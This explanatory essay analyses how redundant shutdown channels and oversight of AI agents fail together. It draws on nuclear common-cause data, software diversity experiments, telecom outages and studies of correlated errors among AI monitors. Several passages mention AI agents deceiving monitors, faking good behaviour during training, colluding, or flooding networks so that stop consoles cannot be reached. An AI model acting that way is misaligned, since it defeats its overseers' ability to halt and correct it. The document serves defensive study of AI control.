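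The third sign Sahoo and Acharya tried sounds the most natural, but it did not work. When damage cuts a network off, other networks withdraw their routes to it, and public archives record the withdrawals. Sahoo and Acharya looked for pairs of networks whose withdrawals surged in the same minute during known incidents. They found none among twelve pairs they had reason to expect would fail together. When they shifted the timing of the records at random, a coincidence appeared in 44% of trials. In the real incidents, withdrawals lasted a long time or came in separate bursts, so those for affected networks rarely surged in the same minute.

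A company might make a similar mistake with its own outage logs. If it searched only for stop channels that failed in the same minute, it could miss a common cause that disabled one channel immediately and the other an hour later, for instance when a backup battery ran out. Searching for overlapping outages would be safer.

Sahoo and Acharya treat these warning signs as reasons to ask a carrier for proof of its physical routes, and they stress that the absence of a warning does not prove independence. For example, the only damaged pair that their distance test missed was C-Lion1 and BCS East–West. These cables cross the Baltic Sea and come ashore 357 kilometres apart, yet both were damaged in the same incident, about eighteen hours apart.

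## How often do duplicated systems fail together?

A company that has dealt with every shared cause of failure on its list still has to allow for the ones it missed. Reliability engineers often do this with one number, the share of a channel's failures that also disable the other channels. They estimate it from past failures, so they do not need to know what the next cause will be.

### The beta-factor model

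The simplest version is the beta-factor model, which Karl Fleming introduced in the 1970s for the safety systems of nuclear reactors. Let Q be the probability that a channel fails when somebody needs it. A fraction β (beta) of its failures come from causes that disable every channel at once, and the rest affect that channel alone. Two channels both fail if a shared cause occurs, or if each fails for reasons of its own:

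P(both fail) ≈ βQ + ((1 − β)Q)²

Suppose each of two stop channels fails one time in 100. If their failures are independent, β is zero and the pair fails one time in 10,000. Now suppose each channel still fails one time in 100, but a tenth of those failures are shared. The first term is 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 and the second is 0.009² = 0.000081, so the pair fails about 11 times in 10,000.

With a third channel, the squared term becomes cubed, but the first term does not change. The table gives the expected number of failed stops in 10,000 attempts when each channel fails 1% of the time.

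| Shared fraction of failures (β) | Two channels | Three channels |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 1% | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 4% | 4.9 | 4.0 |
| 10% | 10.8 | 10.0 |
| 50% | 50.3 | 50.0 |

When a tenth of failures are shared, adding a third channel barely helps. Making the two existing channels less alike would help far more, since halving β lowers the figure from 10.8 to 5.9. Halving each channel's failure rate instead, with β unchanged, lowers it to 5.2.

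The earlier example of two stop buttons behind one sign-in service belongs in the bottom row or a little below it. Each button was unavailable about 2% of the time, and the sign-in service caused half of that.

Shared failures make up most of the risk once β is larger than about Q. If each channel fails one time in 100, that threshold is about 1% of failures being shared. If each fails one time in 1,000, it is about 0.1%. For a given β, more dependable equipment therefore reduces the number of failed stops, but it also increases the ratio of the pair's actual failure rate to the rate expected if the channels failed independently.

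### What nuclear power stations record

Probably the most thorough public records of such failures, which engineers call common-cause failures, come from American nuclear power stations. Idaho National Laboratory keeps a database of these failures for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The latest official estimates, in *CCF Parameter Estimations, 2020 Update* (Ma and Kvarfordt, 2022), cover 2006 to 2020. An update with data up to 2025 is due.

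For equipment in general, about 2% of failures in a group of two components are estimated to disable both. In a group of three, about 0.5% disable all three. These general estimates use data from 1997 to 2015 and are about half those for 1991 to 2005.

The percentages are shares of failure events, so they are not quite the same as β. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines an "alpha factor" as the fraction of failure events that disable exactly k components. Out of 100 events in a group of two, then, 98 disable one component and two disable both. That makes 102 component failures, four of them shared, so β is about 4%. If each component fails 1% of the time, the pair fails about five times in 10,000, or five times as often as it would if failures were independent.

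A third component reduces risk more in the data than in the beta-factor model. The model assumes that a shared cause disables every component, but in groups of three, about 1.4% of events disabled exactly two. With these figures and the same 1% failure rate, all three fail about 1.4 times in 10,000. The third component therefore cuts the risk by a factor of three or four, compared with 100 if failures were independent.

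The rate varies widely around the average. The highest estimates are for the moving screens that filter a plant's cooling water, when extreme environmental conditions clog them. About 15% of those events disable both screens in a pair. For motor-driven pumps that fail to start, the figure is about 1%. Screens at one plant draw on the same water, so weeds or ice could block them all together, while a pump can fail to start for many reasons unrelated to its neighbour. Two stop channels that run through one congested network may well be more like the screens.

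These figures exclude the kind of dependency that the insurer found when it checked its telephones. The database leaves out failures that began in equipment outside the components, such as a shared power supply, because analysts model those separately. The 4% is what remains after engineers have mapped the known dependencies, in an industry with strict maintenance rules and decades of experience. A company that has never mapped its stop channels should probably assume a much higher figure.

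The database also records what might have prevented each event. For complete common-cause failures, in which every component in the group failed outright, better maintenance ranked first, closer monitoring and training second, and using different types of equipment or procedures third. Adding a second supplier therefore doesn't solve the problem by itself, since one team can neglect two different machines in the same way.

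Such statistics can make a design look safer than it is, as a mistake in the original 2020 estimates shows. Only five American pressurised-water reactors have two or more emergency feedwater pumps driven by steam turbines. The first version of the report also included plants with one such pump, where a common-cause failure is impossible, and counted every failure there as an independent event. This put the common-cause estimate for pumps that failed to start at about 0.6%. After Ma and Kvarfordt removed those plants, it rose to 2%.

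Even the corrected figure contains almost no information about those pumps. The five plants had no failures to start, single or shared, in fifteen years, so the statistical method returned the general estimate it started with. Data on shared failures are becoming scarcer across the industry. The database has 164 common-cause events for 1997 to 2001 and only 13 for 2017 to 2020, and Ma and colleagues warn that estimates will become harder to make without a new method.

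The evidence is thinnest for digital control systems, the technology closest to AI shutdown paths. Idaho National Laboratory has studied the ones replacing older equipment in nuclear plants and describes common-cause failures as a particular challenge in assessing them. Ma and colleagues distinguish two problems that people often confuse. Redundant copies of a digital controller may fail from the same defect, or one controller may fail and disable several pieces of equipment. Only the first is a common-cause failure in the statistical sense. A controller that several pieces of equipment depend on is a single point of failure and should be shown as one in the system diagram.

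### Programs written by different people

Duplicated hardware wears out somewhat independently, so two motors rarely fail from wear on the same day. Eckhardt and colleagues point out in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* that independence is harder to assume for software. A programming error is present in every copy of a program from the start, and the same input can trigger it in all of them. For such errors, two consoles running the same program have a β close to 100%.

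N-version programming is meant to keep duplicated systems from failing together. Several teams write the same program separately, all the versions run at once, and the majority answer is used. The early case for it assumed that programs written independently would also fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reported a large test of that assumption.

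Nine students at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program to decide from radar readings whether an imaginary missile defence system should launch an interceptor. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project. After each program had passed 200 tests, Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a carefully checked reference program.

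Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) gives 127 as the number of shared failures expected if the programs had failed independently, about a tenth as many.

Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which makes no difference in exact arithmetic but sometimes does after rounding. More than one forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in two ways, with the angle between them either zero or 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so people working separately make mistakes in the same places. They did not blame the specification.

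One working stop channel is enough, with no vote needed, so shutdown fails only when every channel fails. The published table of coincident failures allows a rough calculation of how often that happens. A single program failed on about 700 inputs in a million. Two programs chosen at random both failed on about 13, more than thirty times the roughly 0.4 expected if their failures had been independent. Three programs all failed on about one. Separately writing a second program, and then a third, was therefore still well worth doing.

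### The dispute and the repeat experiments

Algirdas Avizienis, one of the inventors of N-version programming, and several of his former students argued that Knight and Leveson had used a casual process with inadequate testing in their experiment, and that a more disciplined method would have removed most of the faults. Their own project at the University of California, Los Angeles, had produced six programs in six languages. They removed 82 faults before acceptance, and only one pair was identical.

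The strongest point in Knight and Leveson's *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* is that counting identical faults is the wrong measure, because different faults in different parts of two programs can still make both fail on the same input. The Los Angeles team had not published a test of whether failures coincided more often than expected by chance. It had also given its programmers a 64-page specification with detailed algorithms, which left them less room to design their programs differently.

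Knight and Leveson also cited a separate NASA experiment at four universities, which used methods close to those of the Los Angeles project. It produced 20 programs and tested them on 921,000 inputs, and their failures were not independent either. That seems to settle the narrow question of independence, but not how much a better process might reduce the overlap, which neither side had measured. Cai, Lyu and Vouk still described the correlation of faults as a matter of debate when they analysed a later project in *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*.

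In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment by giving the 1986 specification to five AI coding tools running 23 models and asking for programs in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests, and 27 of those made no errors on a million inputs. At least two of the other 21 programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

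Most of the overlap came from one geometric mistake. The specification in effect requires the smallest circle that contains three points, but many of the programs calculated the circle that passes through all three, which is often larger. This mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs from several companies' tools. Ron and colleagues could compare 146 pairs of faulty programs in different languages, and 81 of those pairs failed on exactly the same inputs.

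Majority voting still helped because it removed the uncommon mistakes, though it left the one that many programs shared. A single program failed on 387 inputs on average, and a group of three failed on 131. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, but no group of three failed more than 419 times.

All these experiments tested small programs on artificial inputs, so their results cannot be used to estimate β for stop buttons. They do give good reason to doubt the common assurance that two control programs are independent because different teams wrote them in different languages. If both teams worked from the same document, and it omits what to do when a stop command arrives during a restart, both programs may handle that case badly.

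### The unused hub in Miami

Statistics on shared failures rarely explain how a company with a working backup can fail to use it. Investigations of single accidents explain this better, but they cannot show how often backups work, because nobody investigates an outage that a backup prevented.

Just before midnight on April 9, 2014, a call-routing hub in Englewood, Colorado, stopped sending emergency calls to 81 call centres in seven states. More than 11 million people lost reliable 911 service for up to six hours, and over 6,600 calls failed. Intrado, which ran the hub, had a second one in Miami that could have taken the traffic immediately. The FCC's *April 2014 Multistate 911 Outage* (2014) explains what went wrong.

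The Englewood software numbered each call that it sent over an older type of telephone line, up to a maximum that its programmers had set. When the count reached that maximum, the software stopped assigning lines. Nothing had broken in the usual sense, and calls over newer lines still went through.

A diagram of the network would have shown two hubs in different parts of the country with no shared equipment, so the network would have passed the check for a single point of failure. But calls could reach the Miami hub only if software or staff switched them there, and neither would do so unless the failure at Englewood was detected. The software classified the fault as minor, so the automatic switch did not operate. The first alarms came an hour after the failure. They were also marked as minor, and staff overlooked several thousand of them. An unrelated outage in Oregon then misled the engineers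 for several hours. At about six in the morning they found the problem and switched the calls to Miami by hand, which restored service almost immediately.

Local backup plans failed for a different reason. When a call centre loses service, its calls can normally go to a neighbouring centre, but in many cases the neighbour also depended on the Englewood hub.

The Miami hub also had the defect, a counter of the same kind, and Intrado later raised the limit at both sites. Miami's counter probably stayed below its limit that night because the hub had handled fewer calls. If Intrado had divided the traffic evenly, which is normally good practice because it keeps a backup in regular use, both counters might have reached their limits at about the same time.

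Intrado also added an alarm based on the percentage of calls a hub completes, which works whatever the cause of a failure. It also made calls that fail at one hub go automatically to the other. According to the FCC (2015), Intrado paid $1.4 million to settle the case, and CenturyLink, the telephone company that had hired it in three of the states, paid $16 million. The FCC had adopted its rules on physically separate circuits four months before the outage, but separate circuits would not have prevented it.

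An AI company could copy the new alarm directly. A monitor that reports "console running" may miss a console that accepts stop commands but doesn't carry them out. A better monitor would regularly send a test stop command and check that a test agent halts.

### Two breakers at Salem

A nuclear reactor's emergency stop is much more like an AI shutdown path. At the Salem plant in New Jersey, electrical power held the control rods above the reactor core, and cutting the power let them fall in and stop the chain reaction. The current ran through two breakers in series, so opening either one was enough to cut the power.

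This arrangement followed the single-failure criterion, the nuclear industry's version of the design rule, which requires a safety system to work even if any one component fails. US regulations count several failures with a single cause as one failure, so the criterion, read literally, covers shared causes. In practice, analysts mostly considered random faults in one component at a time and relied on quality control, testing and maintenance to prevent shared defects.

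On February 25, 1983, low water in a steam generator set off an automatic stop signal at Salem's first reactor, but neither breaker opened. An operator pressed the manual stop button about half a minute later, and the rods fell. A small part in each breaker had stuck instead of releasing when the signal cut its current. Investigators blamed wear and poor maintenance, including a lack of proper lubrication.

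The manual button worked because it also sent current to a second device in each breaker, which opened the breaker by a different mechanism. This difference protected the plant against the shared defect, but the designers had reserved the second device for human operators, so the automatic signal did not use it.

The automatic system had also failed three days earlier, but nobody noticed because an operator had pressed the button at almost the same moment as the automatic signal, and the reactor stopped. Companies that test stop channels could make the same mistake. If staff revoke an agent's credentials and block its network connection in the same drill, the agent halts as long as either method works, so a broken one may go unnoticed. Each channel needs a test with the other switched off.

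The NRC responded by requiring plants with similar breakers to connect the automatic signal to the second device as well. A 1984 rule also required diversity, meaning differently built equipment for the same job. Plants of Salem's type had to add equipment, separate and different from the normal stop system, that starts the emergency feedwater pumps and shuts down the turbine if the rods fail to drop. For some other reactor types, the rule also required a second, different way to shut down the reactor itself.

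Of these cases, Salem gives the strongest reason to build AI systems with stop points that work by different means. A network block and a power switch are unlikely to fail from the same software fault or the same worn part. But the maintenance records in the nuclear database suggest that different equipment still needs separate attention. If a company asks one overworked technician to look after both channels, that person's mistakes could still disable both.

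### Repair tools that ran on the broken network

On October 4, 2021, Facebook and its sister services went offline for about six hours. According to the company's account, engineers doing routine maintenance issued a command meant to measure the capacity of the network that joins its data centres, but it disconnected all the data centres instead. A checking tool should have blocked the command but had a bug.

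Facebook's name-lookup servers were at many separate sites, but they all followed the same rule. A server that could not reach the data centres stopped announcing itself to the rest of the internet, on the assumption that its own connection was faulty. This is sensible when one site has a problem, because users then go to another. When the data centres became unreachable from everywhere, the servers at every site stopped announcing themselves, although they were still running.

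The engineers who had to repair the network could not reach it because both their normal access and the separate network that Facebook kept for emergencies were down. The loss of name lookup had also disabled many of their internal tools. Facebook sent people to the data centres, where security measures against intruders slowed them down. The company had often practised for large failures but had never simulated the loss of the whole network between its data centres.

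A similar failure struck the Canadian telephone company Rogers on July 8, 2022. During an upgrade, staff removed a filter that limited how much routing information reached the routers at the centre of the network. The extra information overwhelmed the routers, and more than 12 million customers lost service, many of them for most of a day. Rogers's mobile and home internet services both passed through these routers, so customers who had bought both could lose both ways to call for help at once.

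So did the network that engineers used to manage those routers. An independent review for Canada's telecommunications regulator found that staff took about 14 hours to identify the cause. Many of them also relied on Rogers for phone and internet service, so they had trouble reaching one another. The company had to send out SIM cards from its competitors.

In both companies, a map of customer traffic would have shown plenty of spare equipment. The dependency lay in the tools for controlling that equipment. A shutdown path uses the same kind of tools, because a stop command is a management command. Stop commands are most urgent when something has already gone wrong. An agent that floods a company's network with traffic, through malfunction or misuse, could block the console needed to stop it.

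Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, had an outage in November 2025 that combined several of these problems. According to the company's report, a database change doubled the size of a configuration file. The software that read the file had a fixed limit on the number of entries, like the call counter in Englewood, and crashed when the file exceeded it. Because Cloudflare copies the file to machines throughout its network, thousands of separate machines received the same fault within minutes. Customers needed to log in to Cloudflare's control panel to route their traffic around the company, but most could not because the login page depended on another Cloudflare service that had stopped working.

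The insurer's network block has the same weakness if the provider's control interface runs on the provider's own network. The insurer's telephone line to a technician avoids the problem if the phone uses another carrier. After the Rogers and Facebook outages, it would be reasonable to require at least one stop channel that works when the company's network, sign-in service and name lookup are all down, and to hold a drill with all three switched off.

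### Estimating β for stop channels

No public database appears to record how often two stop channels for an AI system fail together. A company could try to measure this in drills, but double failures are too rare to count directly. As a rule of thumb, if n drills produce no double failures, the true rate is below 3/n with 95% confidence. A year of weekly drills without a double failure therefore shows only that the rate is below about 6%. To show that it is below one in 10,000, the company would need about 30,000 drills, which would take nearly 600 years at one a week.

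Single failures are more common, and each one helps estimate β. When a channel fails a drill, staff can find the defect and immediately check whether the other channel has it too. If two of the first twenty defects are in both channels, β is perhaps 10%, although with so few cases the true figure could easily be 2% or 30%. Such a check would also have caught the problem at Salem three days earlier, if anyone had noticed the first failure.

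Analysts using the nuclear database can also learn from near misses, by giving partial weight to events in which components were degraded but still working, or in which the shared cause is doubtful. In one of Ma and Kvarfordt's examples, an event that degraded three components counts as 0.81 of a single failure, 0.18 of a double failure and 0.01 of a triple failure. A company could likewise give partial weight to a stop command that arrived late on both channels.

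Pooling records from many companies would help most, as it did for nuclear plants. The companies would have to report single failures as well as double ones, since β is a fraction calculated from both counts. They would also have to leave out systems with only one stop channel to avoid repeating the mistake with the feedwater pumps.

Until such records exist, any value of β for AI shutdown paths is an assumption, but a designer can still work with a range. If β is between 4% and 50%, two channels that each fail 1% of the time would fail together between 5 and 50 times in 10,000, so a safety case that relies on one in 10,000 is too optimistic across the whole range. The exact value matters little if the design is acceptable even at 50%. A company whose design is acceptable only at 4% is claiming that its stop channels are about as independent as well-maintained equipment in a nuclear power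 station, and it should be able to explain why.

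## Do several people, or several AI monitors, count as separate channels?

The insurer's graph has a separate node for each of its two on-call engineers, so if one is ill or asleep, the other can still stop the agents. But an engineer who is awake, signed in and able to stop them may still not do so. Unlike a working cable, which carries every command that enters it, a person or an AI monitor first has to judge whether to send one.

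Deleting nodes one at a time does not reveal this kind of failure, because the node is intact and may act correctly on most days. Whether it acts depends on the problem, and a problem that misleads one judge may mislead the next. In June 2026, on-call staff at OpenAI saw an alert and decided that the test could continue. A second responder with the same alert and assumptions might well have agreed.

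### Two reviewers who each miss 10% of problems

Suppose two reviewers watch an agent, either of them can stop it, and each misses 10% of real problems. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of problems, or 10 in 1,000. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula for miss rates p₁ and p₂:

P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

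Here ρ (rho) is the correlation between the reviewers' misses. It is 0 if the misses are unrelated and 1 if both reviewers always miss exactly the same problems. If each reviewer misses 10% of problems, the formula becomes 0.01 + 0.09ρ.

| Correlation (ρ) | Problems both miss, per 1,000 | Share of the first reviewer's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 90% |
| 0.1 | 19 | 81% |
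| 0.26 | 33 | 67% |
| 0.36 | 42 | 58% |
| 1 | 100 | 0% |

Reviewers who never meet can still have correlated misses. Suppose one problem in ten is hard to recognise, and two reviewers each miss 55% of the hard problems and 5% of the others. Each misses 10% overall, but both miss about 30% of the hard problems. About 33 problems in 1,000 therefore get past both reviewers, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.25. This happens without any shared component failing, and a list of shared causes would not include it.

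### What people share

People who work together usually have similar information, similar training and the same employer. Airline landings show how much this can matter, because two trained pilots watch each one and the rule for abandoning it is explicit. Airlines require a go-around, in which the crew climbs away and tries again, if the approach is unstable, for example because the aircraft is too fast or descending too steeply below a set height.

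Crews go around in only about 3% of unstable approaches, according to a 2017 report by the Flight Safety Foundation, a non-profit organisation. The report found that many pilots considered the criteria for a stable approach too strict and that airline managers tolerated the violations. The second pilot probably adds little protection here, because both pilots read the same instruments, work under the same managers and know from experience that most unstable approaches end safely.

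Reliance on automation can also make two people fail together. In 2000 the psychologist Linda Skitka and colleagues compared pairs with individuals on a simulated flight task in which an automated aid was sometimes wrong. Pairs were as likely as individuals to miss a problem the aid didn't flag and to follow its mistaken instructions.

In a 2023 experiment on double-checking a machine, Dietlind Cymek and colleagues in Berlin asked 42 people to look for defects in images of circuit boards. Half of them believed that a robot had already inspected the boards. Of five defects that the robot missed, people working alone found about 4.2 on average (a miss rate of about 16%), and people working with the robot found about 3.3 (about 34%), although both groups looked over about as much of each board. The sample was small, but the result suggests that a miss rate measured when a reviewer works alone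 may underestimate the same reviewer's miss rate in a pair.

People may also see a problem and leave it to somebody else. In a 1968 experiment, John Darley and Bibb Latané had students talk over an intercom from separate rooms. One of the speakers, actually a recording, seemed to have a seizure. Of the students who thought they were the only listener, 85% went for help before the seizure ended. The figure fell to 62% when they thought one other person was listening, and to 31% when they thought there were four others.

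Extra listeners would barely change the chance that someone goes for help, which is 85% with one listener. If two real listeners each had a 62% chance of going, independently, the chance that at least one would go is 1 − 0.38² ≈ 86%. With five listeners at 31% each, it is 1 − 0.69⁵ ≈ 84%.

The escalator death near Boston looks like an example of this, but the details are more complicated. According to the press accounts Perez cites, riders passed the trapped man on the adjacent staircase, and two of them pulled at him briefly before moving on. Nobody called for help for about twenty minutes. So at least two people saw the problem and tried to help, but didn't press the button that would have stopped the escalator. They may not have noticed it, or may not have thought it was theirs to press.

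Such inaction is unusual. Perez also cites a study of security-camera footage from several countries, in which at least one bystander intervened in nine out of ten public conflicts. But a company should not depend on somebody volunteering. Gaube and colleagues argue that organisations must assign oversight to particular people and train them for it. They also warn that some arrangements make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so.

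### Can another guard lower security?

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, American officials were adding guards at nuclear sites. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, the political scientist Scott Sagan (2004) similarly warned that extra guards could increase the risk they were meant to reduce. A new guard might be working with the attackers, guards might rely on one another and do less, and an organisation that feels safer might take more risks. In AI oversight, the equivalent of the last mistake would be giving an agent wider permissions because two people are watching it.

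Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, examined Sagan's numerical example of guards relying on one another. One guard alone is 75% effective, and each additional guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, so six guards are useless. Bunn pointed out that this result depends heavily on subtracting a fixed amount for each added guard. If each additional guard instead multiplies every guard's effectiveness by 0.85 or 0.95, six guards are no longer useless. The table gives the chance that at least one guard is effective.

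| Guards | Subtract 15 points | Multiply by 0.85 | Multiply by 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

The second guard helps in every column. The columns differ on the effect of the third and later guards, and Bunn found no public data to show which is closest to the truth. He considered multiplication more plausible, since many sites employ large guard forces and evidently do not find them useless.

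Extra guards can also make each other more effective. Bunn cites interviews in which guards at some American nuclear plants said they would probably run from a terrorist attack because they were hopelessly outgunned. A larger force might stand and fight. It could also assign two people to each critical task, so that no traitor could act alone. But a site that expands its force in a hurry may overwork its guards or hire less carefully.

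*How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) later simulated a simple security system with a growing number of guards. Adding guards could make the system less secure because of faults that disabled every guard at once. Shirking alone only wasted effort, but it made those shared faults worse. Overconfidence did not cause a backfire. These results support Sagan's reasoning but do not show that real guard forces behave this way, because a simulation only works out the consequences of its assumptions.

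Real cases are hard to interpret too. Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, recalls NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed on its return to Earth, apparently because switches had been installed upside down. More than 100 people had taken part in reviews. Norman suspects that nobody found the mistake partly because there were so many reviewers, but they could also have missed it if they had all worked from the same wrong drawing.

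### How alike are the mistakes of AI monitors?

An AI monitor that has no information about a second monitor cannot leave the work to it, so a company can avoid some of these human problems by using several such monitors. But different AI models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong.

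| Set of answers | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Using models from different developers helped only a little. In the Helm data, two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers about 2 percentage points more often than otherwise similar models from different companies. Accuracy mattered much more. Agreement rose by about 13 points when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average. In the HuggingFace data, a shared company added about 7 points and a shared basic design about 8.

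Models from different companies can also make the same mistakes. One model from Google and one from a company called Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in its group. They too found that models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes. This is a problem for oversight because companies want to use their most capable models as monitors.

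Goel and colleagues also had nine models grade other models' answers. The graders gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after controlling for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model graded 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice version (51% to 41%).

These results can't be used directly in the formula for two reviewers. A monitor usually either raises an alarm or doesn't, so two monitors that are both wrong about an action automatically agree. Several studies from 2026 come closer to measuring the quantity that matters, which is how often both are wrong at once.

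In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave 1,000 pairs of sentences to nine models from seven families, meaning groups of related models, usually from one developer. The models had to decide whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli counted the majority answer of 100 people as correct. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into an effective number of independent votes:

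n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

This number cannot exceed 1/ρ, or about 2.6, however many such models a company adds. The correlation was 0.44 for models from the same family and 0.39 for models from different families. Each of the three most similar pairs contained models from two different companies. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.46.

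Using models from different families made more difference in *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 combinations of models and instructions to check product labels for online shops. The correlation was 0.53 within families and 0.34 across them. The panel still amounted to only about 2.6 effective votes, but it did better than any of its members.

People seem to make more varied mistakes than AI models do. Kohli estimates that ten people provide between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes on the same kind of task. That comparison favours people, because their own majority's answers were counted as correct. In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and cites typical values of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. A person and an AI monitor might therefore make a better pair than two AI monitors, if the person doesn't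 just follow the monitor. None of these studies tested such a pair.

Gorbett and colleagues ran the study closest to the two-reviewer example. They tested pairs drawn from 15 models on true and false claims and counted how often both models accepted the same false claim. They read each model's verdict from its internal activity, using a simple classifier called a probe. With one type of probe, choosing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate at which both accepted a false claim fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that rate rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

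The benefit was so small because, in the formula, the joint miss rate depends on how often each model is wrong as well as on the correlation. In the two-reviewer example, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the problems that both miss from 42 to 33 in 1,000. Lowering each reviewer's miss rate from 10% to 7%, with the correlation still at 0.36, reduces them to 28. A more accurate monitor can therefore be a better choice than one whose errors are less correlated with the other reviewer's.

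Pairs varied much more than the averages suggest. The share of false claims that both models accepted ranged from 0.5% to 29%, depending on the pair and the dataset. A company that picks its second monitor by brand has little idea where in that range its pair will fall.

### One alarm or a majority

Most of these studies combine the models' answers by majority vote, which makes extra models look less useful than they would be in a shutdown path. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. That doesn't help in an exam, where nobody knows which model to believe, but the designer of a shutdown path can let any one monitor pause the agent.

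In Kohli's results, the best of the nine models was wrong on about 282 of the 1,000 sentence pairs, and all nine were wrong on 51. If each pair had been a problem to detect, and one correct monitor had been enough to raise the alarm, the nine together would have missed about 5% of problems, compared with 28% for the best model alone. Nine independent models with the same error rates would have missed fewer than one in 1,000. Adding monitors is still worthwhile, but multiplying their miss rates together greatly exaggerates the benefit. When one monitor is enough to raise the alarm, any one of them can also cause a false alarm.

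A stop that requires two reviewers to agree would fail more often than one that needs only a single reviewer working alone. If each reviewer misses 10% of problems and their misses have a correlation of 0.36, at least one of them misses a problem 15.8% of the time (0.1 + 0.1 − 0.042, where 0.042 is the chance that both miss it).

These figures all concern honest mistakes on fixed questions, and an agent that deliberately deceives its monitors is a harder case. The tested models are also older than those companies now use. If the trend Goel and colleagues found has continued, newer monitors are probably more alike.

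### Do alignment methods fail together?

Companies also rely on several layers of alignment methods, which aim to make an AI system behave safely in the first place. Dung and Mai (2025) asked in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* whether these layers are separate.

They considered seven methods:

- human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training favours the better ones
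- AI feedback, in which another model does the rating according to written principles
- weak-to-strong training, in which a less capable supervisor trains a more capable model
- debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge
- representation engineering, which finds and alters the internal activity linked to concepts such as honesty
- Scientist AI, a proposed system that explains and predicts but does not pursue goals
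- iterated amplification, in which a person splits a task into parts for weaker AI systems, and a new model learns from the combined result

Dung and Mai then listed seven conditions that might defeat a method and judged which methods each one threatens. The check used for the insurer's shared causes also works on their results. The table lists the methods that, in their assessment, clearly survive each condition.

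| Condition | Methods that survive |
|---|---|
| Developers will not pay much for safety | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong training, representation engineering |
| Capabilities jump or become extreme | Representation engineering, iterated amplification |
| Models learn to fake good behaviour early in training | Debate, Scientist AI, iterated amplification |
| AI systems collude | Human feedback, representation engineering, iterated amplification |
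| Training on a narrow bad task causes broad misbehaviour | Representation engineering, Scientist AI, iterated amplification |
| Checking work is not much easier than doing it | Representation engineering, Scientist AI, iterated amplification |
| Good behaviour in training carries over badly to new situations | Scientist AI |

The first three methods are the easiest to add to current training, but five of the seven conditions threaten all three. Using them together would therefore give much less protection than three independent layers, though a company could still describe them as three layers. Debate and representation engineering complement each other better, since only the last condition clearly threatens both. Scientist AI is the only method that would still work under that condition, but Dung and Mai expect systems built that way to be substantially less capable for the foreseeable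 future.

Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and it rests on careful argument rather than measurement. They count a condition if it creates a non-negligible chance that a method fails, which is much less definite than a power cut. The table can help researchers choose which combinations to test, but it cannot give a failure rate.

### Making the judges more independent

The most direct improvement is to give each judge different information. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) makes this point about AI systems that review code. A reviewer with only the code can check whether it is consistent, but not whether it does what it was supposed to do. The insurer has the same problem if both engineers read logs that the agents wrote. One of them could instead watch the bank's record of payments, which would show money leaving even if the agents left it out of the logs.

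A judge with a different employer may be less exposed to the pressures that keep airline crews from abandoning a landing. The insurer could ask someone at its bank to watch the payments. That person could freeze them, but this alone would not meet the insurer's definition of a stop, so they would also need authority to order the cloud provider's technicians to switch off the racks. No experiment described here measures how much a separate employer helps.

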